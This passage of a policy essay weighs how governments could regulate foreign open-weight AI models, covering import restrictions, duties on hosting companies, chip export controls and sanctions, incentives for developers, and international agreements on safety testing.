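**Import restrictions** would go further. The Commerce Department can ban technology that it considers a security risk because a foreign adversary controls the supplier. It used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology in January 2025. Just Security suggests that the department could also stop American companies from hosting particular Chinese models or sending data to their developers, and that published tests would help the department defend such an order in court.

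American businesses would probably obey the order, and Chinese developers would lose customers. But it would not remove copies from private machines or stop attackers, which was Amodei's objection to a ban. The power also fits an equivalence rule poorly because it depends on who controls the supplier. A well-protected Chinese model could be banned while an equally capable American follower with no safeguards stayed on sale. To reward safety, the department would have to exempt models that passed the comparison.

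### Duties on companies that host the model

Most people who use a large open-weight model don't run it themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes and need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cloud companies rent out models of this size, and many of those companies are in countries with working regulators.

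A host can restore most of the controls of a closed service, such as filters, customer checks and bans. A regulator could therefore apply the equivalence test to the host's service. The host would be allowed to offer Wren if Wren with the host's protections is as safe as the reference model. The cost would fall on the host, which earns money from the model and is within the regulator's reach.

Hosts now do little of this testing in public. Just Security notes that Microsoft once announced that it had tested R1 before offering it, but that its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly. Just Security also found no public claim by Amazon or Google that they had specifically tested a Chinese model.

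Small hosts would find it expensive to test every model they offer. The Manhattan Institute brief *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) attributes the low prices of Chinese models to competition among hosts, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If every host had to do its own testing, only the largest might continue hosting. Hosts could instead share one assessment of each model, and each would then have to prove only that its own filters and monitoring worked.

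The greater weakness is that attackers can avoid careful hosts. They can rent servers and load the weights themselves, use a host in another country, or wait for a smaller model with similar skills. Duties on hosts would raise the cost and risk of an attack and would probably stop many amateurs, but they would delay a well-funded criminal group by only a few days.

### Export controls and sanctions

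The directive that suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how strong American export controls can be. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nobody could have disabled models whose weights were already published. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only where somebody keeps control of something the follower needs.

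The obvious option is to tighten controls on advanced chips, which could lengthen the time followers need to catch up with leaders. Evaluators would then have more time to test and defenders more time to fix flaws. Bills in Congress would tighten the limits on chip exports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese companies that distil American models without permission.

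Cheap followers are harder to stop in this way than expensive ones. At the rate assumed earlier, a thousand chips could train Wren in about three months, and a thousand chips would be easier to obtain or hide than the hundreds of thousands a leading company uses. Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot got access to advanced chips partly through clusters in Thailand. Merrow would still need more chips to serve many customers, but if it published the weights, other companies could run the model for them.

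Chip controls also give a follower no reason to become safer, because they deny chips to developers with excellent safeguards as well as to those with none. A government could offer chip licences to developers that submit their models for testing. That would give foreign developers some reason to comply with the rule, but American officials who want to slow China's military use of AI would be unlikely to accept it.

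### Offering followers something in return

A government that can't compel a foreign developer may be able to offer it a benefit instead. The Manhattan Institute proposes such a bargain for leading American developers, which want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

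This could reduce the use of poorly protected follower models without any authority over their developers. Businesses that now choose Qwen or DeepSeek because there is no good American alternative could plan to use a tested one. But strict evaluators would reject the most capable versions, so customers would still have a reason to prefer Chinese models. If evaluators were lenient, more dangerous capabilities would become available for anyone to download. The leading developers might also decide that protection from competition law was not worth helping their rivals catch up.

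A similar offer could go directly to followers. A developer that proved equivalence might qualify for government contracts or get some protection from lawsuits if its model later caused harm. Legal protection is riskier because it weakens the developer's reason to keep looking for faults. Anthropic's framework opposes giving the companies it would cover immunity, or a presumption against liability, for complying with a federal law. Access to contracts is safer, and a government can withdraw it from a developer whose safeguards fail.

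### Agreement between governments

An international agreement could solve several of these problems. If the countries where followers are based required the same tests, a developer couldn't avoid them by moving. One institute could assess the reference model, and others could accept its results. Drug regulators already share work this way. The FDA, for example, relies on European inspections of many drug factories, which avoids duplicate inspections.

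Efforts to reach foreign models could build on existing international cooperation. Just Security reports that the United States, the United Kingdom and eight other governments share methods for evaluating AI. The tests of Kimi K3 showed that two institutes can assess a foreign model together within days. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU also supports a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

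Agreeing on methods is much easier than agreeing to block a model. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged in autumn 2026 that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared it would harm innovation. China would have to restrain companies whose open models have won it customers worldwide, and it would want the same limits on American companies. An agreement among only some countries would still help with closed services, which each member could block at home. It would fail for open weights if even one country stayed out, because a developer there could publish a model that people everywhere could download.
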